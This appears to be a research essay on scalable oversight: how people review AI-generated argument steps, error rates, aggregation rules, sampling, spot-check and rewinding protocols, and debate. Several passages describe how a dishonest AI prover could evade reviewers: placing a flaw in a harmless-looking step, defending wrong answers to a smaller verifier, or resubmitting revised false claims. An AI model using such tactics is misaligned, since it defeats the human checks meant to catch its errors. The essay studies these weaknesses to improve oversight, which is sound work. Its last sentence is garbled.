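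Participants could tell to some extent when the model was wrong. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's original answer had typically risen about 4.5-fold if it was right and 2.2-fold if it was wrong. So they usually became more confident in wrong answers too, but by less. Each person had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer. In 40 of these cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions will be less useful against a model that is consistently wrong or one that lies well.

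Reading arguments for both sides made people more cautious. The odds they gave to the model's answer typically rose 2.9-fold, compared with 5-fold for those who had not read the arguments. People who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a reviewer might do better after seeing the best case against a step as well as the case for it.

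The second study gave people more time, better pay and access to the web. Web research made them more confident in the model's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of a second group of 39 participants, who received $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have treated each detail they confirmed as evidence for the whole answer, even if the error was somewhere else.

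The list of things to look up didn't help, perhaps because experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). Ten other people answered the questions with web searches alone and averaged 73%, about the same. The two best, at about 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while the two worst got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers did harm, but the spread suggests that accuracy depends a lot on who the reviewers are.

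Reviewing single steps should protect people from one form of this bias, because someone who sees only line 4 of an argument can't trust it more on the grounds that the earlier lines were correct. But the reviewer still knows, or can guess, that the step came from a capable AI system, and may approve it for that reason. If 95% of the system's steps are sound, a reviewer who approves every step is right 95% of the time and catches no errors. The share of right verdicts is a poor measure of a reviewer, so researchers need to report false passes and false alarms separately.

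Experts also judge a step partly by its source. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, interviewed eight mathematicians, and four said they would be quicker to assume a dubious line was wrong if a student had written it than if a mathematician had. One said he would never finish his grading if he gave students the benefit of the doubt he gave colleagues. It isn't clear which standard such a reviewer would apply to a language model. The lenient one is probably more dangerous, because the reviewer would work hard to find a reason why a strange step might be right.

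### Rejecting an argument for the right reason

People can correctly reject an argument without finding what is wrong with it. Weber cites an earlier experiment in which he and Lara Alcock gave 13 mathematics students a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting every rejection as a sign that the student had found the flaw would have overstated the number who did by a factor of three.

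Most experiments on scalable oversight record only the reviewer's verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets of long solutions in which experts have confirmed that the reasoning is right or described what is wrong with it. One includes expert labels for about 4,000 individual sentences on surgery, law and Lojban, which makes it the most useful for studying step-level review. Researchers can use these labels to test whether a reviewer objected to the right sentence and for the right reason.

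The team also had experts do the task, for comparison with models. The following table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. These scores measure how well a judge identifies correct items, so a judge who approves everything can get a fairly high score. The third column gives that judge's score, calculated from the numbers of correct and flawed items.

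| What the experts judged | Experts' F1 | F1 for approving everything | Flaws that experts identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical questions (one clinician) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban (one expert) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 87% |
| Sentences about law | 0.91 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.89 | 0.50 | 60% |
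| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasons | | | 26% |

On the medical questions, the clinician did little better than someone who approved every answer. The best model scored 0.94 and found 80% of the flaws, and models have improved since. But a single clinician is a weak baseline, because the correct labels came from several clinicians and the questions were chosen to be difficult.

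The experts did much better on individual sentences, which is encouraging for step-level review. But they worked through whole arguments, so their scores do not show how well they would have judged a sentence on its own. In law, they could usually tell good sentences from bad ones but gave the expected explanation for only 59% of the flaws. A model compared their explanations with the expected ones, and it may have rejected some that described the same flaw differently.

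Faulty reasoning that led to the right verdict was the hardest to diagnose. Experts identified the flaw in 26% of these arguments, and the best model in 40%. This may be because readers who see a wrong conclusion know to look for an earlier mistake. A reviewer who sees only one step from the middle of an argument seldom has that clue.

### How often experts disagree

Mathematical proofs ought to be the easiest case, since a step in a proof either follows or it doesn't. Weber gave his eight mathematicians up to eight short arguments in number theory and asked them to think aloud while deciding which ones were valid. None of them specialised in number theory. They read 225 lines whose validity they could judge:

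| What they did | Lines |
|---|---|
| Accepted the line immediately | 122 |
| Accepted it after working out a reason | 77 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

For the 77 lines that needed some thought, the mathematicians constructed a proof only 15 times. They relied on an informal argument 33 times, and in 19 cases they accepted a general statement after trying examples. For instance, one line correctly claimed that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even number a, and a mathematician accepted it after checking only a = 2.

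These shortcuts worked well. On six of the eight arguments, everyone who reached a verdict agreed. But half of the mathematicians could not tell whether a particular line was correct in one of the valid proofs, which had appeared in a mathematics journal. They had at most 45 minutes for the four harder arguments, whereas checking a proof for publication can take weeks.

The only serious disagreement concerned a five-line argument, supposedly by a student, that if n² is a multiple of 3 then so is n. The student writes n² as n·n = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n. This follows from the well-known theorem that if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors, but the student doesn't mention the theorem. All eight mathematicians noticed the omission and knew how to fill the gap, yet five called the argument invalid, two called it valid and one declined to decide.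 They agreed about the mathematics but did not know whether a student on that course was allowed to use the theorem without stating it.

Reviewers of AI-generated steps will face the same question, since each step leaves something unsaid. If the instructions do not specify what a reviewer may take for granted, two competent people can understand a step in exactly the same way and still give opposite verdicts. The categories in Pseudo-Formalization, which distinguish a genuine gap from an acceptable omission, would at least show that the reviewers disagreed about what the step could leave out.

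Seven of the eight mathematicians also worked out the structure of the whole argument, for example whether it was a proof by contradiction, before checking individual lines. A reviewer who receives only a single step has to skip this stage.

Reviewers may still disagree about an argument after someone explains a flaw in it. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was valid, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers gave the mathematicians who accepted it a reason not to, most did not change their minds. Presumably they had already seen the problem or did not think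 it serious enough to invalidate the proof.

One argument may not be typical, and there is evidence that mathematicians usually agree. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the ordinary proofs were valid. Because this consensus was about accepting proofs, it does not show how reliably mathematicians would agree on an error.

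In newer studies of AI-written proofs, experts agree less about errors than about final results. *IMProofBench* (2025) reports 144 comparisons between experts who graded the same attempts at research-level problems. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong. Their overall grades, from 0 to 3, matched in 56.2% of cases. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, two experts graded each solution where possible and a third settled disagreements. If the first two disagree because they have different standards, the verdict depends on who the third expert is.

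High agreement can also hide disagreement about errors. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged individual points from human and AI reviews of research papers. Two experts judged each of 908 points and agreed 85.8% of the time on whether the point was correct. But because they considered most points correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. If both experts rejected roughly the same number of points, the published figures imply that when one rejected a point, the other also rejected it only a little over a third of the time. This is indirect evidence about steps in an argument, which, like points in a review, are short claims that an expert has to judge.

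### After software has removed the mechanical errors

In step-level review, experts judge the steps of an argument after software has removed the mechanical errors. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately they do this for arguments by 2026 models. Existing studies tested amateurs, used simpler arguments or let experts see the whole text.

The people in these studies may have had an easier task, in one respect, than people who review arguments after software has checked them. Software is best at catching wrong sums, broken references and formal contradictions, so the errors left for people will more often be missing premises and unsupported leaps. Ought's judges overlooked errors of this kind, and only 39.4% of Park and colleagues' participants reported them.

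Suppose that reviewers have the same detection and false alarm rates as those participants, and that 50 out of 1,000 steps contain an omission while the rest are sound. The reviewers would object to about 20 of the 50 faulty steps, missing the other 30, and to about 147 of the 950 sound ones. Only about 12% of their objections would be justified. Experts with clear instructions should do better than this, but nobody knows by how much. Even with a false alarm rate of only 5%, they would object to about 48 sound steps.

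A proper test would give experts single steps with their premises and definitions, and a written standard for what they may take for granted. Other experts would judge the same steps while seeing the whole argument. Both groups would have to explain their objections, so that researchers could tell whether they had found an error or only suspected one. The sentence labels in *FindTheFlaws* would be a good starting point, but most of its solutions are too short and too easy for current models. For harder arguments, someone would first have to establish which steps are wrong, which is difficult for the same reason that people need step-level review. Planting errors in sound arguments avoids this problem, but reviewers who can find planted errors may still miss errors that a dishonest prover chose because they are hard to see.

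## From verdicts on steps to a verdict on the whole argument

How often reviewers are wrong about a whole argument depends on their error rates for single steps, the number of steps, whether errors tend to occur together, and the rule that combines the step verdicts into one.

The simplest rule rejects the argument if any step fails. This suits a chain of deductive steps, where one gap leaves the conclusion unproved, but the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound argument grows with the number of steps. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, a sound argument of 50 steps passes with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%.

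| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

The last three columns show the chance that a sound argument passes. At the 15.5% false alarm rate of Park and colleagues' participants, about one in 4,500 sound 50-step arguments would pass.

The share of sound arguments that pass depends heavily on whether false alarms are independent across steps. If the false alarms, which affect 2% of steps, all fell on the same few badly written arguments, 98% of sound arguments would pass. If they were spread so evenly that every 50-step argument got exactly one, no sound argument would pass.

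### When every step has passed

Now suppose that all 50 steps pass, but each accepted step still has a 1% chance of being wrong. That is half an error per argument on average, and the chance that an argument contains no error depends on how the errors are distributed:

| Distribution of errors | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same argument | 50% |
| Independent | About 61% |
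| All in the same 1% of arguments | 99% |

The chance cannot fall below 50%, whatever the dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general theorem, which Patrick Suppes established in 1966. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, U. If a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Γ, then

U(φ) ≤ Σ U(γ), summed over every premise γ in Γ.

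Here the premises are that each of the 50 steps is right, and the conclusion is that all of them are. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 50 × 1%, or 50%. With 100 such steps the upper limit reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything, although if errors were independent there would still be a 37% chance that every step is right. Keeping the doubt about a 50-step argument to at most 5%, without assuming independence, requires an error rate of 0.1% per step.

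Real arguments can be far longer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a system in which AI agents prove statements and a separate model call reviews each proof. One of its results, about a way of numbering the points of certain trees, rests on 1,609 statements that the reviewing model accepted and no person has checked. If errors are independent, a 90% chance that all of those proofs are right requires that no more than about one in 15,000 accepted proofs be wrong.

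### The preface paradox

A reviewer may accept every step of an argument and still doubt that all of them are right. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a book's author in the same situation. The author believes each statement in the book but, because readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Each belief looks reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

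Makinson's tentative solution was that each belief can be rational even though the set of them is not. This implies that the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set, which Makinson found "perhaps unwelcome". By 2012 he was willing to conclude that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, he also calls joining uncertain conclusions with "and" unreliable, but partly restores the practice as a "lossy" rule.

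Two statements that are each 99% certain may be only 98% certain together, and the loss grows with each further statement. A manager who approves a 50-step argument because reviewers have approved every step isn't allowing for this loss of certainty. The reviewers have done nothing wrong, but the manager would do better to decide first how much doubt about the whole argument is tolerable, then work out how reliable the steps have to be.

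### Combining probabilities

Reviewers can also give each step a probability instead of a pass or a fail. If they estimate how likely each step is to be right assuming all the earlier ones are, the product of their estimates is the probability that every step is right. If they rate each step without that assumption, the product is correct only if errors are independent.

Two other methods are to take the lowest probability or the average. They can give quite different results, as two invented arguments of ten steps show:

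| Argument | Product | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The lowest of the step estimates is the most optimistic estimate they allow for the whole argument. It is right only if, whenever another step fails, the weakest one fails too. The average does not estimate the argument's soundness, and in a long argument it can hide a step that is almost certainly wrong.

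*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compared the three methods in a test where one model scored the steps of another model's mathematical solutions. The choice of method had only a small effect on average accuracy. But the scores guided a search among possible solutions, where their relative order matters. Someone who must accept or reject a single argument has to rely on the actual value of the score, and 0.60 and 0.95 would probably lead to different decisions. *AgentV-RL* (2026) treats the two tasks differently. It averages the confidence of two model verifiers to pick the best of several solutions, but counts a solution as correct only if both verifiers accept it.

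All these methods treat every step as necessary, which is too strict for arguments with some redundancy. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be unsafe, because one wrong report could make that false, but it seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, because that is false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong.

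A refined version of Suppes's theorem allows for this by giving less weight to premises that the argument could do without. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, each of the 629 reports has a weight of 1/30, so the uncertainty of "at least 600" is at most 629 × 1% ÷ 30, or 21%. If the errors were independent, the uncertainty would be less than one in a billion. Adams and Levine stress that independence is an inductive assumption, which does not follow from logic. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but its conclusion is unjustified without that assumption.

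### Why more reviewers may not help

A second or third reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of flawed steps and rejects 5% of sound ones:

| Reviewers and rule | Flawed steps accepted | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% |
| Three with independent errors, majority decides | 22% | 0.7% |
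| Three with independent errors, one objection is enough | 3% | 14% |
| Three who always make the same mistakes, either rule | 30% | 5% |

Taking a low percentile of the reviewers' probabilities, as Ought did with its film-review judges, is close to letting one objection decide, so adding reviewers can add false alarms. Suppose eight people judge each step, and each independently gives a very low probability to 5% of sound steps. A sound four-step argument would pass 19% of the time if one low estimate were enough to reject a step, and 79% of the time if it took two.

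Reviewers often make the same mistakes because they see the same material. One false claim in Ought's experiment was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. The full review made clear that they were adults, for instance by mentioning that one had finished college, but no short quotation did. Ought describes such cases as ones where the false claim is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone but less than 10% likely given the whole text. Adding judges who see the same quotations would only make the wrong verdict look better supported, so it would help more to give one judge the full review.

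A model that reviews its own work is an extreme case of shared error. In one test of Ansatz, the agents that wrote the proofs also reviewed them, and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh call to the same model then reviewed 206 of the accepted proofs and rejected 20. Jiang and colleagues did not choose the 206 at random, and some of the 20 rejections may have been false alarms, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a fresh start helps. They add that a fresh start does not make the errors statistically independent. A model that has misunderstood a theorem may well misunderstand it in every call.

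### What a rejected step does to the rest

When a reviewer rejects a step, everything that depends on it loses its support, including steps that other reviewers have approved. Ansatz records which earlier statements each proof uses. If its main agent withdraws a statement, the software also removes every statement that depends on it, directly or indirectly. This works only for dependencies the agents declared.

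A related tool for analysing manuscripts keeps the verdict on a step separate from any doubt the step inherits. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate it with a short text and reviews written in advance. The text includes a false lemma, that the product of two odd numbers is even, and a theorem that follows from it, that the square of an odd number is even. Because the inference is valid, the tool marks the theorem as locally checked but blocked by the error in the lemma. An unreviewed corollary inherits the same error. The tool spreads doubt only along references in the text, not along connections inferred by a model.

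Separating the two kinds of verdict also prevents double counting. If 20 steps rely on one bad premise, and reviewers mark the premise and all 20 steps as wrong, the argument seems to have 21 errors when it has one.

Jiang and colleagues treat a rejected dependency as a reason to reassess later statements, not as proof that they are false. If a conclusion also has separate support, that support still stands. When a reviewer rejects line 4 of the valve argument for leaving out the controller's command, line 5 loses its support. But the author can add a premise that the command takes half a second and change line 4 to 3.5 seconds. Reviewers then have to judge the new premise and lines 4 and 5, but not the first three lines again. A rule that only accepts or rejects would waste this information, so a third outcome that sends the argument back for repair is worth having.

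### Counting evidence instead of steps

Zhang and colleagues first fix δ, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim, and then work out how many checks the claim must pass. This requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the prover answers.

Freivalds' test, for example, checks whether the product of matrices A and B is C. A person picks a random list t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

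Two numbers describe a check:

- q is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. For Freivalds' test it is 0.5.
- c is a lower limit on the probability that the person carries out the check correctly.

A false claim fails whenever the person carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The claim therefore passes with probability at most

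1 − c(1 − q).

This limit allows for the worst case, in which a person who makes a mistake always passes the false claim.

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by the inverse of the limit. The reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if any check fails or if time runs out first.

To see why this works against any prover, suppose the claim is false and the evidence stands at M. The next check either multiplies M by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)), with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), or reduces it to zero, so the expected evidence after the check is at most M. The prover can adapt its answers to everything that has happened, but this doesn't help because q and c have to hold after every possible dialogue. The evidence started at 1, so its average over many such reviews is at most 1. If the evidence reached 20 in more than one review in 20, that average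 would exceed 1. With δ at 0.05, the reviewer therefore accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time.

This is Ville's inequality, a standard result about processes that do not rise on average. The proof does not require independent checks or an honest prover. The evidence is not a probability, so a value of 20 does not mean the claim is 95% likely to be true.

### A worked case

Take q = 0.5, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The limit is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the evidence has to reach 20:

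| Checks passed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 19.9 | 36.1 |

Five passes fall just short, so the claim needs six.

A true claim also has to pass all six checks. Let a be the lowest probability that an honest prover answers a question adequately. The chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is at least (a × c)^n. If the prover answers adequately 95% of the time, this minimum is (0.95 × 0.9)^6, or about 39%. If the prover always answers adequately, it rises to only 53%. The real chance may be higher, since a person who carries out a check badly can still pass a true claim. To guarantee a 90% chance of acceptance with six checks, a × c would have to be at least 98.3%.

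Adding checks makes both sound and flawed arguments less likely to be accepted. The limit on false acceptances therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum. Sometimes the minimum is higher than the maximum, so no number of checks can meet both limits.

### When many small checks beat one large one

Zhang and colleagues compare five rounds of Freivalds' test with multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices, given the same total effort. The targets are to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

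| | Multiplying the matrices | Five rounds of Freivalds' test |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| True claim accepted, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Meets both targets | No | Yes |

Correct multiplication exposes every error, but the person is assumed to multiply correctly only 93.8% of the time. Five is the only number of rounds that works, because with four the upper bound on false acceptances is too high, at 6.5%, and with six the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims is below 90%.

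If γ is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true claim, n equally reliable small checks meet both targets when the person carries out each one correctly with probability at least as high as both of these:

- (1 − δ^(1/n)) / (1 − q), to keep out false claims
- (1 − γ)^(1/n) / a, to let true ones through

For the five rounds, with a = 0.99, these are about 90% and 98.9%. Each small check must therefore be 98.9% reliable, whereas one exact large check would need only 95%. Many small checks work better when people cannot do the large one reliably enough and the small ones are so easy that people almost never get them wrong.

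In the matrix example, the assumed mental load is 0.20 for the multiplication and at most 0.014 for each small check. If the multiplication's load were 0.10, it would also meet both targets, with a false-acceptance limit of 3.4%.

Small checks that seldom expose an error are of little use. If a person checks one randomly chosen requirement out of 100 at a time, with c = 0.9, they need 332 passes to reach the same threshold, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is practically zero.

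### The missing human numbers

Nobody has measured c or q for people who review AI-generated arguments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that would give people equal time to check a claim all at once, in parts, or in parts with evidence on request.

Both limits have to hold whatever the prover does, including when it gives accurate answers in a form that makes the check harder, so a measured average would not be enough. In Freivalds' test, q can be derived algebraically, but nothing comparable limits how often a false inference in a step written in English looks right.

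Shared mistakes among reviewers undermine this method as well. A flaw that five readers have missed is probably one of the harder ones to notice, so the sixth reader is likely to have a lower chance of noticing it. Park and colleagues' participants reported 39.4% of omissions. If every new reader had at least that chance of noticing a flaw, six approvals would bring the chance of a false pass below 5%. Because later readers' chances are probably lower, six approvals may not be enough.

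In simulations with models in both roles, acceptance rates changed from one set of questions to another. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers but did not use the prescribed checks or the evidence threshold.

| Questions | Right first answers accepted unchanged | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 198 science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
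| 513 harder questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |

On the harder questions, the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions, Haiku accepted 12. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference between 12 and 18 could easily be due to chance, and a prover trained to deceive might succeed much more often.

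Even with reliable values for c and q, the guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim. If a prover can revise a rejected claim and resubmit it, each false version has its own 5% chance of being accepted. If 20 false versions are reviewed independently, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%.

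## Reviewing only some of the steps

People may not have time to review every step of a long argument, let alone review each one several times. If they review a random sample, their chance of finding a flaw depends on how many flaws there are. When exactly one of n steps is flawed, a sample of k steps includes it with probability k/n. In an argument of 200 steps, a sample of 60 would miss the flaw 70% of the time, and reviewers would need to sample 190 steps for a 95% chance of including it. When 5% of the steps are flawed, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however long the argument is.

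| Flawed steps in a very long argument | Random checks for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling steps works worst for a deductive chain, because one bad step can ruin the whole argument. A dishonest prover needs only one, so nearly every step the reviewer samples will be sound. Sampling works much better when the conclusion would be false only if many steps were wrong.

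If 5% of an argument's steps are flawed and reviewers notice every flaw they look at, checking 60 steps exposes at least one flaw about 95% of the time. If they notice only 39.4% of the flaws, as Park and colleagues' participants did with omissions, that falls to about 70%.

Reviewers could instead focus on the steps that look most suspicious, which FaithSieve uses a model to find. This should catch more honest mistakes than random sampling, but a dishonest prover would put the flaw in a step that looks harmless. That wouldn't help it against random sampling, as long as it has to submit the whole argument before it learns which steps people will review.

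### Human judgment as an oracle

Cryptographers can check a computation of millions of steps with very little work. Roughly, the prover rewrites the record of the computation in an algebraic form that spreads any error across many places, and the checker looks at a few places at random. This would remove the main weakness of sampling, which is that it can easily miss a single bad step among a million good ones.

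But the algebraic form comes from the rules of the program that did the computation, and nobody can write a program that determines whether a person would accept an inference. Researchers therefore treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but whose inner workings are hidden. The standard cryptographic methods do not relativize, meaning that they do not work with every possible oracle.

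*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no method can fill this gap in general. For some t-step computations that consult an oracle whose answers are random but fixed, the number of questions the checker must itself ask the oracle grows in proportion to t. This holds even if the checker can question the prover over many rounds and the prover has limited computing power.

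Suppose 1,000 people each answer yes or no, and the claim is that the number of yeses is even. A prover can misreport one answer and do everything else correctly. A checker who repeats 60 of the questions has a 6% chance of catching the error, and algebra can't raise that chance because the other 999 answers contain no information about the false one.

Human judgments follow patterns, though, and someone who has seen a reviewer's verdicts on a hundred steps can often guess the next one. The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, but it does not rule out methods that use these patterns. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one question to the oracle is enough if its answers follow a polynomial of low degree. But that question is about a random point that usually corresponds to no real question. A person would not know how to answer it, although one can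 calculate the answer when the oracle is a database.

### Conclusions that survive some wrong answers

Another result from the same paper has more to do with human review. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever no more than a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For such a computation, a single prover can convince a checker who asks people only about 2/ε of the questions. In the version that relies on cryptography, the procedure is as follows:

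1. The prover works out every question that the computation puts to people, and the answer to each. It sends the checker a short fingerprint of the whole list, which commits it to every entry.
2. The prover gives a standard cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the answers in the list lead to the claimed conclusion. This part needs no human judgment, because the list stands in for the oracle.
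3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they belong to the list, and people answer the same questions. The checker rejects the claim if any answer differs.

Without the fingerprint, the prover could use false answers in the calculation and give true ones whenever somebody asked.

Suppose the conclusion is false. More than a fraction ε of the answers in the list must then be wrong, because with fewer wrong answers a robust computation would still have reached the right conclusion. The probability that 2/ε random checks all miss the wrong answers is at most

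(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < e⁻² ≈ 14%.

If ε is 5%, this takes 40 human judgments. With 90 judgments, the probability falls below 1%, whether the full list has a thousand entries or a billion.

The procedure assumes that every question has one fixed answer and that an honest prover can find it. In practice, an AI system would have to predict what people will say, and people disagree. If its predictions are wrong for 3% of the questions, it will pass 40 spot-checks without a mismatch only about 30% of the time. The checker could tolerate a few mismatches but would then need more judgments. The procedure also treats human answers as correct, so it can't catch mistakes that most people make.

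### Which arguments have this redundancy

Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this does not help enough with a deductive chain. Suppose five people would each approve all 50 steps of an argument, giving 250 answers. Changing three answers about the same step reverses the verdict on that step, and therefore the conclusion. The conclusion stays the same after any two changes but not after every set of three, so ε is 2/250, or 0.8%. The checker would then have to ask 2/ε = 250 questions, as many as there are answers. However many people review each step, the formula never gives fewer than 200 questions, four times the number of steps.

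Sampling saves work when a conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence and does not need all of them. In Adams and Levine's telephone survey, the conclusion that at least 600 of 629 people are Democrats holds even if any 29 of the reports are wrong. That makes ε about 4.6%, so 44 spot-checks would do instead of 629. Literature reviews and large audits may have similar margins. The 7-second margin in the valve argument is different because it protects the conclusion from small errors in the figures, but not from one large error such as using the wrong manual.

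Many arguments probably combine the two structures. A report might establish from 300 studies that a treatment usually works, then reach a recommendation in six further steps. Reviewers could sample the studies but would have to judge each of the six steps. Nobody knows how often AI systems produce such arguments, and Chen and colleagues list as an open question which realistic tasks are robust.

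### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a saved copy of the model's state, which is possible only because the prover is a program. The checker saves the state just after the model has fixed its answers, then restores it before each spot-check and asks about one entry. The model can't adapt its answer to the earlier questions, because in the restored state it has not received them.

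This requires no cryptography, and it works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider that an advantage because AI is putting cryptography's assumptions under closer scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-discovered results against the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. If those results are correct, they also give a faster algorithm for the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on.

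However, the guarantee fails if the model can leave notes anywhere that rewinding doesn't erase, so the checker would have to cut off an agent's access to outside files and other agents during the check.

Guan and colleagues tested the procedure with a small image classifier in place of a human judge. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels and is right for 59.4% of random selections. The claim to be checked was that most of the six-pixel selections in a long list, all from one image, point to a particular digit. As the list grew from 256 selections to about 67 million, the median number of classifier answers the checker needed at each size stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false claim was below one in a trillion.

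So few answers were enough because changing about 30% of the answers would typically have left the conclusion the same, and the team had chosen images with a comfortable margin. The team also acknowledges that a checker could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many answers at random. The prover becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers, such as using early ones to choose later questions. The test did not include such a case.

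In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) offer a way around the negative result that works even for deductive chains. Whoever answers a question digitally signs the question and answer together. The prover can then show that it has genuine verdicts on every step, without the checker having to ask anyone again. Somebody still has to judge each step once, so this saves work for later readers but not for the original reviewers. The checker also has to trust the signers.

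### Letting an opponent choose the step

People don't need to search for a flaw if someone else knows where it is. Irving, Christiano and Amodei built on this idea in 2018 when they proposed debate, in which a second AI model argues against the first. The first model, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the opponent picks the one it disputes. The prover then breaks that part down further, until the dispute is about a single step that a person can judge. If every part splits in two, ten rounds can single out one of 1,024 steps.

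In the valve argument, an opponent that knew the manual was for a smaller valve would dispute line 2, and a person would decide the debate on that one point. This works even if the argument has no redundancy, because an opponent that knows about the flaw can dispute it directly.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which argues for the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. Training might produce a model that argues for the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie, but this may not be the case in every subject. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add that the models must not hold back good counterarguments during training, and that the people judging the final steps must be right often enough. They did not think a strong safety argument based on debate was possible yet.

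The experiments they review had mixed results. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. The improvement did not carry over to cases where debaters and judges had much the same information and the debaters were merely more capable. These cases are closer to step-level review, where the reviewer can see the step but may not understand it.

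A single judgment is also an idealisation, because people give different answers to the same question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets out a procedure from 2024 that allows for this. The prover estimates, for each uncertain step, the probability of a yes. The opponent can stop the debate where it thinks an estimate is wrong, and the checker then puts only that step to the oracle, many times, to measure the true probability. The number of repetitions is

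192d² log 100, where d is 150K rounded up.

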